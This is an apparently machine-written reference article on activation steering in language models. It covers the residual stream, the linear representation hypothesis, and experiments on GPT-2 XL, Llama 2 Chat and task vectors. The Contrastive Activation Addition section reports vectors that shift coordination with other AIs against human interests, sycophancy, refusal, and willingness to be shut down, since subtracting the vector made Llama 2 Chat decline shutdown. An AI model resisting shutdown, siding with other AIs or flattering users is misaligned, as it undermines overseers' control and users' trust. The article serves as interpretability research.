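# Activation Steering Vectors in Language Models

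## Activations, prompts and what it means to add a vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to make some behaviour or concept more or less likely in the output. The model's weights and the text of the prompt do not change. Researchers have used steering vectors to change the sentiment of generated text, the language of a model's answers, how often it refuses harmful requests and its tendency to flatter users. Names for the technique include activation steering, activation engineering and representation engineering.

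In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained a network that assigned a vector to each word. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (University of Tübingen, 2025), treats this word arithmetic as the forerunner of steering. From 2023 onwards, researchers tried the same arithmetic on the activations of full language models.

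### From text to the next token

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In Braun's illustration, "cat" becomes 1777. The model then looks up the vector for that number, called the token's embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position.

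The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 100 activations at each layer.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear transformation to every token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural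 networks, associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate, since the stream does no processing of its own. Information added to it persists until a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that certain components do this. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. None of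 the 4,096 individual numbers therefore has special status, which is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions.

Prediction happens at the last token of the input. Attention only looks backwards, so this is the one position with access to the entire prompt. The model multiplies the final activation there with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, pair by pair, and sums the products. The resulting scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

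p(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ exp(u_k · h)

Here u_w is the output vector of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

### The steering operation

Steering inserts one extra addition into this process. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes it as

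h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the target concept and a negative α pushes it away. Because every later layer works from the same running sum, the addition carries forward to all of them. It can also reach later tokens, whose attention draws on the altered position.

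Suppose a model's final activation has only two numbers instead of several thousand, h = (1, 2). Its vocabulary has two words, with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their logits are 1 and 2, so the first word has probability e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.27. Let the steering vector be v = (1, 0).

| Strength α | Activation after steering | Log-odds of the first word | Probability of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
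| −2 | (−1, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | (7, 2) | 5 | 0.99 |

A word's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of not getting that word, which here means getting the other word. The log-odds rise by exactly 1 for each unit of strength. Two units raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, but the next four add only another 0.26 because the probability cannot exceed 1.

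Suppose the vocabulary contains a third word with output vector (0.5, 0.5). Steering at strength 2 raises its logit from 1.5 to 2.5 and its odds relative to the second word from 0.6 to 1.6, even though v wasn't chosen to affect this word. In general, adding the vector changes the logit of word w by α(u_w · v), so it raises or lowers the logit of every word whose output vector has a component along v, depending on the sign of that component.

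Concepts can overlap in the same way as words. Braun recounts that in word embeddings, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "nurse", because the direction for gender shared a component with directions for professions. Braun also cites a case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The toy example adds the vector at the very end, whereas most experiments add it somewhere in the middle, and the nonlinear layers that follow may amplify, redirect or cancel the change.

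### Four open choices

The vector v in the equation can come from several sources. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), the earliest method for language models subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on an opposing prompt. Later work obtained a more stable direction by averaging such differences over many contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in the target property but otherwise match as closely as possible. The result is a difference in means, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. Other methods extract the main axis of variation among activations on contrasting inputs, or derive a vector from a model's activations on worked examples of a task. v can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

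A researcher must also choose the layer at which to add the vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of sentiment, toxicity and political perspective found the strongest effects around the middle of the network. One study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other properties got its best results at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues regard why the middle layers work best as an open problem, since the existing theory concerns the last layer.

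Akar contrasts an early method that adds the vector at a single token position with a successor that adds it at every position during generation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests a compromise in which a random gate turns the vector on or off at each token.

The last choice is the strength, α. A low α may have no visible effect, while a high one can damage the text. An intervention's capability cost is the accuracy, fluency or relevance lost because of it. Strengths from different experiments are hard to compare, because doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α. Having four choices also makes failures hard to interpret. When a vector does nothing, the model may have no usable direction for the concept, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer, too few examples or too small an α.

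### Changing the text instead

Most people who want a language model to behave differently change the prompt by adding instructions, examples or both. The model adapts to this material without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, a capable model continues with the French for the fourth. Each worked example is called a shot, so a zero-shot prompt has none and a many-shot prompt has dozens or hundreds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) counts learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt as another form of in-context learning.

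Prompting only requires a way to send text to the model, but the instructions and examples take up part of the context, and the model has to process them along with the user's question. Steering takes up no context, but as Akar notes, it requires having the weights and being able to alter activations at every generation step, which rules out anyone who can only use the model through a chat interface. Computing a vector also takes example data, though Braun says it takes less than fine-tuning usually needs. Fine-tuning, the third common way to adapt a model, changes the weights through further training. A developer can combine all three methods by steering a fine-tuned model that also has a long prompt.

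Prompting and steering both affect the model's output through the residual stream. An instruction at the start of a prompt influences the next token because attention carries information from it into the residual stream at the last position, while a steering vector changes the residual stream directly. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the effect of a page of instructions can be reproduced by adding a single vector, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

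### Reading an activation and intervening on it

Besides its use for control, steering interests researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. Much of their work relies on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects a model's activations on positive and negative sentences, trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. If the classifier is linear, its boundary is flat, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is a candidate direction for sentiment.

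Probe results depend on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, judges that early work largely overlooked this issue. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network to show that a model need not use that information. The network receives three integers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another the sum of all three, and another the third integer. The output weights are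 0, 1 and 0, so only the total reaches the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit reads the partial sum without error, but replacing the 5 with 50 would leave the output at 9.

The same gap appears in trained models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model that predicts missing words, and measured how much its predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was uncorrelated with how much the property mattered to the task.

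Their experiment is an intervention, because they changed the activation and observed the effect on behaviour. Steering is also an intervention, but it adds to the activation instead of removing something from it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) cites a case where researchers subtracted a multiple of a sentiment direction from the residual stream, and the model then generated text of the opposite sentiment. This is evidence that later layers respond to the direction, which probe accuracy could not have provided. It is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily represents sentiment. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that switches refusal on and off may not be the only structure behind refusal or fully explain it.

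### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why adding a vector should work is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a space. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

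Bigelow and colleagues separate three claims within it:

- A linear classifier can read a concept off an activation.
- Adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation steers the output.
- The activation as a whole is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the intensity of its concept.

In symbols, the last claim is h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, where d₁ is the direction for the first concept and β₁ is its intensity in the current text. Bigelow and colleagues also require different directions to be nearly perpendicular, meaning d₁ · d₂ is close to zero. The other claims then follow in part. The dot product of h and d₁ is approximately β₁ times the squared length of d₁, because the other terms are close to zero, so a linear classifier can recover the intensity. Adding αd₁ to h changes β₁ to β₁ + α and leaves the other intensities unchanged. But the output changes only if later layers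 use that direction, so a direction that works for reading a concept may not work for intervening on it.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and many researchers suspect that models represent far more concepts than that. Barez and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis and regard it as unproven for large models. If it is true, some directions can be only nearly perpendicular, and pushing along one will also affect others.

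The hypothesis also has a strong version, in which all the features that a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. They propose that anyone making a claim of this kind should specify the model, the location inside it, the feature and the set of inputs, and whether the claim concerns the presence of information or its use. Such local claims are enough for steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that its own argument for steering does not require the hypothesis to hold for every concept, layer or model.

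## Vectors from pairs of prompts: GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 Chat

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed each steering vector from two short prompts, without any training. They call the method Activation Addition. Later that year, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs instead of using one. The conference version lists Panickssery under the surname Rimsky, so some later work cites the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

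Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 (2023). Both models are several generations old, and the results are now of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

### Forerunners

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes word arithmetic in which each word has one fixed vector. A language model computes new activations for every text, so it wasn't obvious that the same arithmetic would work there. Turner and colleagues recount earlier work on image generators, which had some success shifting a network's internal variables along a direction that corresponded to smiling.

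Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make a language model write a particular sentence. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, repeatedly changing it slightly in the direction that most increased the probability the model assigned to the sentence. They kept the model's weights fixed.

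Adding the vector at the sixth layer made the model reproduce sentences of up to 128 tokens with a perfect score of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between word sequences. Adding it only at the first step of generation still gave 99.8. Adding it to the embeddings instead gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

To get a vector for a concept rather than a single sentence, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, averaged those of 100 negative reviews, and took the difference. They added 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland", and the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive to negative worked less cleanly. At a strength of 1.5, a sentence praising the taste of some food turned into repetitive text about bitterness, and it became "the taste is unpleasant" only at a strength of 2.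 The method also needed a new round of gradient descent for every sentence.

The other forerunner, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner (2023), studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese always lay near the top-right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway. They found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that depth to +5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, though some squares were much harder to target than others.

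Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors by combining activations from separate runs of the network. One of these vectors made the network ignore the cheese, and Turner (2024) calls it the "cheese vector" in the blog post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*. Activation Addition applied this approach to language models.

### One pair of prompts

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights and activations of 1,600 numbers. It is a plain text predictor that nobody had trained to follow instructions. Activation Addition steers it as follows:

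1. Write two prompts that differ in the target property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the activations on the second prompt from those on the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the differences by the steering strength.
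6. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled differences to the activations at the first positions, and let the model continue.

In symbols, for each position i that the pair covers,

h_i ← h_i + c(h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations on the two steering prompts and c is the strength. The "vector" is really a short row of vectors, one per position. "Anger" and "Calm", for instance, each split into two tokens. The first vector is the difference between "Ang" and "Cal", and the second is the difference between "er" and "m". GPT-2 XL also places a marker at the start of every text. Since both prompts begin with the same marker, the difference there is zero and the addition changes nothing.

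For the pair "Love" and "Hate", Turner and colleagues chose layer 6 and a strength of 5. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The researchers hand-picked these examples. For each demonstration, they generated three pairs of completions and printed the pair they found most compelling. They had also tried various prompt pairs before settling on the ones they show, and they dropped one of twelve demonstrations because its first three completions were unimpressive.

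They also reported failures. Adding "Love" at layer 10 and strength 3, without subtracting "Hate", left the model insulting the reader. A wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences. They also tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a particular scream, but the steered model wrote about dying and trailed off into nonsense. The vectors for anger and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome worked on GPT-2 XL but not on the larger Llama 1 13B.

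The added vectors were large. At strength 10, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to, so it mostly replaced the model's own information at those positions. The text still stayed coherent. One likely reason is that the later tokens of the prompt kept their own activations and were affected by the altered ones only through attention. The researchers found that adding the vector at later positions steered the text more strongly, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

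As a control, they added a random vector with the same length as the anger vector at strength 1. They saw little change in the text, although by their measure the random vector altered the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector's effect therefore depended on its direction as well as its size.

### Weddings and salad spinners

Turner and colleagues measured how precise the intervention is on ordinary web text, since printed examples can't show this. They computed a vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings", and added it at layer 16 with strength 1. Then they sampled 300,000 documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and measured perplexity with and without the vector. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The vector reduced perplexity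 to 0.875 times its normal value on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994 times, on other sentences.

The researchers also measured how the probabilities of single tokens changed in 500 of the documents. "Bride" gained the most. Its average log-probability rose by 1.62, which made it about five times as likely, and its typical probability went from roughly 0.13% to 0.65%. "Wedding" and "weddings" became about 2.8 and 2.7 times as likely, "married" 2.4 times and "dress" 1.8 times. Two tokens unrelated to weddings were also among the biggest gains. "OG" became 2.4 times as likely and "08" twice as likely, and the researchers suspect that their directions overlap with the one for weddings. "Image" fell the most, by about 30%.

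A few-fold increase in probability at each token adds up over a longer text. About 2% of GPT-2 XL's unsteered completions of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" mentioned weddings. Adding the vector at layer 6, where it worked best, raised this to more than 90%. Vectors for other topics made completions on those topics 5 to 20% more frequent, except for art, where the effect was smaller.

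To check whether steering harmed the model's other capabilities, the researchers used ConceptNet, a collection of 29,774 fill-in sentences about everyday facts, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the right answer is "water". They counted how often the right answer appeared among the model's most probable tokens, and the wedding vector made a negligible difference. This is good evidence that a topic vector can preserve a model's knowledge of unrelated facts, but they tested only one vector and did not test reasoning.

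### Toxicity and sentiment on newer models

A later version of the paper adds experiments on OPT, a 6.7-billion-weight model from Meta, and on Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The vector was again "Love" minus "Hate". In the toxicity test, the models continued prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and an automated service scored the results. In the sentiment test, the models continued film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The researchers measured disfluency as the output's perplexity under GPT-3.

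| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered to steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 to 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 to 6.7 |
| Share turned from negative to positive | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.4 to 21.0 |
| Share turned from negative to positive | Llama 3 8B | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.1 to 15.2 |
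| Share turned from positive to negative | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 9.0 to 24.2 |
| Share turned from positive to negative | Llama 3 8B | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 to 8.6 |

Toxicity fell by 16% on OPT but by only 5% on Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with. The effects on sentiment were larger, and so was the loss of fluency. The steered text was slightly less relevant to the prompt in every case.

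Turner and colleagues report that steering beat prompting on OPT, but they compared it with only one prompt, which performed badly. That prompt gave a toxicity of 0.200, which is worse than using no prompt, and a disfluency of 54. They took these figures from an earlier paper that had sampled its text with different settings.

### Averaging over hundreds of questions

A vector from a single pair reflects every difference between the two prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and typical context. To address this, Panickssery and colleagues made the two prompts in each pair almost identical and averaged over many pairs. They call this method Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

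Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. In one example, the developers ask the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse. One version of the text ends with "A" and the other with "B", so the two differ in a single token. The researchers run the model on both versions, record the activation at the answer letter, and compute

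v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, target answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where N is the number of pairs and a(…) is the activation at the chosen layer. This is the difference in means from the previous section, and unlike Activation Addition it yields a single vector. The researchers add it at every position after the user's message.

The activation on a single answer letter seems to hold information about the behaviour that comes next, such as sycophancy. Attention connects the letter to the text of the option it stands for. When the researchers let Llama 2 Chat continue writing after an answer letter, it usually justified that answer, even when it would normally have chosen the other one.

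To see why averaging helps, split the difference for pair i into a part b that all pairs share and a part n_i that is peculiar to the question:

v = b + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)/N

If the n_i are independent and have no preferred direction, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 290 pairs it is about 1/17 of the length in a single pair, and with 1,000 pairs about 1/32. The difference between the answer letters also cancels if the target answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, because "A minus B" is then added as often as it is subtracted. But averaging does not remove features that all the pairs share. If the sycophantic options are always more cheerful than the others, the sycophancy vector will contain some cheerfulness.

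The experiments covered seven behaviours. Most of the questions came from existing test sets by Anthropic, and GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal.

- **Coordination with other AIs** (360 pairs): siding with other AI systems over human interests.
- **Corrigibility** (290 pairs): accepting correction and changes to its goals.
- **Hallucination** (1,000 pairs): making up facts, or accepting a false premise in the question.
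- **Myopic reward** (950 pairs): preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.
- **Survival instinct** (903 pairs): the model's attitude to being shut down.
- **Sycophancy** (1,000 pairs): agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.
- **Refusal** (408 pairs): declining to answer.

The name "survival instinct" is misleading because a high score, in the paper's scoring instructions and system prompts, means that the model accepts being shut down. Llama 2 Chat agreed to let its developers unplug it when the vector was added and declined when the vector was subtracted.

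### Multiple-choice answers and system prompts

Llama 2 Chat is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further, partly on human ratings, to hold conversations and avoid harmful answers. It can follow a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, so Panickssery and colleagues could compare the vectors with written instructions. The system prompt for corrigibility, for example, describes the model as "always willing to be corrected or changed by your human user".

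The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model assigned to the target answer on 50 new questions per behaviour. The vector acts at layer 13 with a strength of 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
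| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct (acceptance of shutdown) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector alone raised six of the seven scores. It had a larger effect than the system prompt on four behaviours and a smaller one on three. Adding the vector to the system prompt raised five scores further but slightly lowered those for sycophancy and refusal. Sycophancy is the clear exception to the paper's claim that the method steers all the tested behaviours consistently, because at this strength both adding and subtracting the vector made sycophantic answers less likely.

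The researchers also wrote system prompts that ask for the opposite behaviour. Subtracting the vector while using these prompts lowered the score further in six of seven cases. The refusal score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, but the scores for coordination and myopic reward changed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

The effects of the vector and the system prompt clearly add up for most of these behaviours. It is less clear whether the vector works better than the prompt, because the system prompts were only about a sentence long. The researchers tried several, but they acknowledge that more effort might have produced better ones.

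Readers had already raised this objection to an earlier comparison in Turner's post, which used worked examples instead of system prompts. Turner reported that steering was better than the examples at raising or lowering the model's sycophancy. In the comments, readers noted that on the 13-billion-weight model, sycophantic examples had increased sycophancy more than the vector had. The non-sycophantic examples also seemed to increase it, which suggested that something was wrong with them. One of the researchers agreed that the criticism was fair, since nobody had optimised the examples. Throughout the comparison, the default system prompt had also told the model to be honest, which may have distorted the results.

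### Open-ended answers and finetuning

Choosing between A and B is an artificial task, and the vectors came from questions in the same format, so Panickssery and colleagues also tested free-form answers. In one test, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. Adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 with strength 2 led the 7-billion-parameter model to call this "a great idea", while subtracting the vector led it to reply that it could not recommend such a diet.

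GPT-4 rated how strongly answers like these displayed the target behaviour, on a scale up to 10. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector at strength 1 raised the average rating for myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70. The rating for sycophancy, which had not risen on the multiple-choice questions, rose from 0.58 to 1.26. The rating for refusal stayed at 4.62. The text got worse at higher strengths, so the researchers kept to a limited range.

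They then compared steering with finetuning on the same multiple-choice data. They trained the 7-billion-weight model to pick the target answer, or its opposite, and rated its open-ended answers in the same way.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | Finetuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
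| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct (acceptance of shutdown) | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Finetuning alone had a larger effect than the vector on five of the seven behaviours. The vector added to the effect of finetuning in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward. For refusal, it more than reversed the effect of finetuning. Finetuning failed only for sycophancy. Training the model to choose sycophantic options did not make its open-ended answers sycophantic, and the model reached only 44% accuracy even on new multiple-choice questions.

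Turner's post had claimed that steering outperforms finetuning, based only on sycophancy results. The later results show that sycophancy was not typical. The post also described the benefits as additive, but readers noted that the experiment could not show this for reducing sycophancy, because both methods had already brought the rate close to zero.

Computing a steering vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning took ten minutes on two. The researchers did not tune the finetuning settings, so finetuning might achieve better results than those in the table.

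### Layers and general knowledge

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found that, for all seven behaviours, the effect peaked at around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. The activations change shortly before this peak. When the researchers projected the smaller model's activations on refusal questions onto two dimensions, refusing and complying answers overlapped at layer 9 and formed separate groups at layer 10.

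A vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and at some earlier layers it worked even better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply after about layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information for further processing, so changing it comes too late. The test used the same strength at every layer, but activation vectors get longer with depth, so the addition was relatively smaller in later layers. This may account for some of the drop.

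Vectors from the base Llama 2 model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so chat training seems to have left these directions largely in place.

To test general knowledge, the researchers used 570 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school and university subjects, and reduced each one to two options. The unsteered 13-billion-weight model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers concluded that steering has no significant effect, but guessing would score 0.5, so the largest drop, from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's lead over guessing. Most of the other changes were much smaller. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the score by 0.02 and adding it lowered the score by 0.03.

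### What steering was supposed to add to prompting

Both papers argue that steering can do things that prompting cannot. Turner and colleagues point out that a token is either in the prompt or not, while a vector can have any strength. They also suggest that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt does. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be able to write eloquent mathematics, but if its training data contained none, it will assign such text a low probability after any prompt. Adding one vector for eloquence and another for mathematics might activate both abilities at once. Turner and colleagues present this as speculation and do not test it.

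The researchers also tested whether a vector does anything more than a prompt would. They put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence of their web text and compared the result with the wedding vector. On wedding-related sentences, the extra word reduced perplexity to 0.890 times its normal value, close to the vector's 0.875. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity to 1.132 times normal, while the vector left it almost unchanged. They also tried adding only the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, which had little effect on the text. The steering effect therefore depends on what the earlier layers compute from the words. These tests show that the vector doesn't merely insert an extra word, but a longer or better prompt might still match it.

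Panickssery and colleagues make a similar case for Llama 2 Chat, on the evidence that their vectors moved scores beyond what their system prompts had achieved. They attribute this advantage to the vectors' adjustable strength and to the hundreds of examples behind each vector, which isolate a behaviour better than a single instruction. They also expect steering to help bring out internal states that are hard to trigger by prompting alone. Later sections describe subsequent work that compared steering with prompts on a much larger scale and found more cases where CAA fails.

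Akar, whose thesis is dated August 2026, approached the question from the other side by searching for a text that has the same effect as a given vector. The vector in question makes a model answer in German. It is a difference in means between German and English versions of the same questions and answers. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer, and Akar added the vector to the activations of these tokens at four layers. The resulting activations became the target. An algorithm then looked for a suffix of 20 tokens to append to the user's message so that the model would produce the target activations by itself. It minimised

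L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

where x is the message, s is the suffix, a(x, s) is an activation that they produce together, t is the corresponding target, and the sum runs over the formatting tokens and the four layers. The search began with a row of x's. At each of 250 steps the algorithm used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tried out hundreds of suffixes that differed in one token, and kept the best.

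On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts, and the suffixes did so for 86.7%. Akar then reversed the procedure by measuring how each suffix changed the activations and averaging these changes into a new vector. This vector produced German answers to 80% of the prompts, so for this behaviour text and vectors can largely replace each other.

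German is an easy case, since anyone can ask for an answer in German. The thesis also provides some evidence for the point about discrete tokens. When the algorithm could use arbitrary embeddings in the suffix instead of those of real tokens, its success rate on Gemma at half the usual strength rose from 53% to 97%. Evidently, some activations that a vector can produce are hard to reach with a short string of real tokens, or at least hard for this algorithm to find.

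## Replacing worked examples with a vector

A capable language model given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →" infers the task from the three pairs and continues with "light". In late 2023, three research groups tried to store the inferred task in a vector so that the model could answer correctly without the examples. They called their vectors task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors.

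Most tasks in this work apply a rule that maps an input to an output, such as a word to its antonym or a country to its capital. Each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can measure how much of the accuracy gained from examples a vector can reproduce.

### Copying one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles such a prompt in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples into a vector, and the later layers apply that vector to the query. In symbols,

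T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

where S is the set of examples, x is the query, T is the model's output on both together, θ(S) is the task vector and f is the second stage. Nothing in the architecture forces this separation, because every layer can draw on both the examples and the query. The researchers enforced it as follows:

1. Write a prompt of antonym pairs that ends in a dummy query, such as "big →".
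2. Run the model and record the activation at the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run with only the real query, "dark →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the activation at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. The last step replaces the activation instead of adding to it. This erases any information about the word "dark" already stored at the arrow, so the later layers have to retrieve it again through attention.

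Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models, all from 2023 or earlier. They chose L for each model on separate data, and the best value was always an intermediate layer. On average, the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy from the examples, while models without examples reached only 10 to 20%. The table shows accuracy on the two running tasks for four of the models.

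| Model | Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Antonyms | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-J 6B | Capitals | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Antonyms | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Capitals | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B | Antonyms | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 7B | Capitals | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
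| LLaMA 13B | Capitals | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The vector worked less well on other tasks. GPT-J converted letters to lowercase with 100% accuracy from examples but only 46% from the vector. The smallest Pythia model translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples and 26% from the vector.

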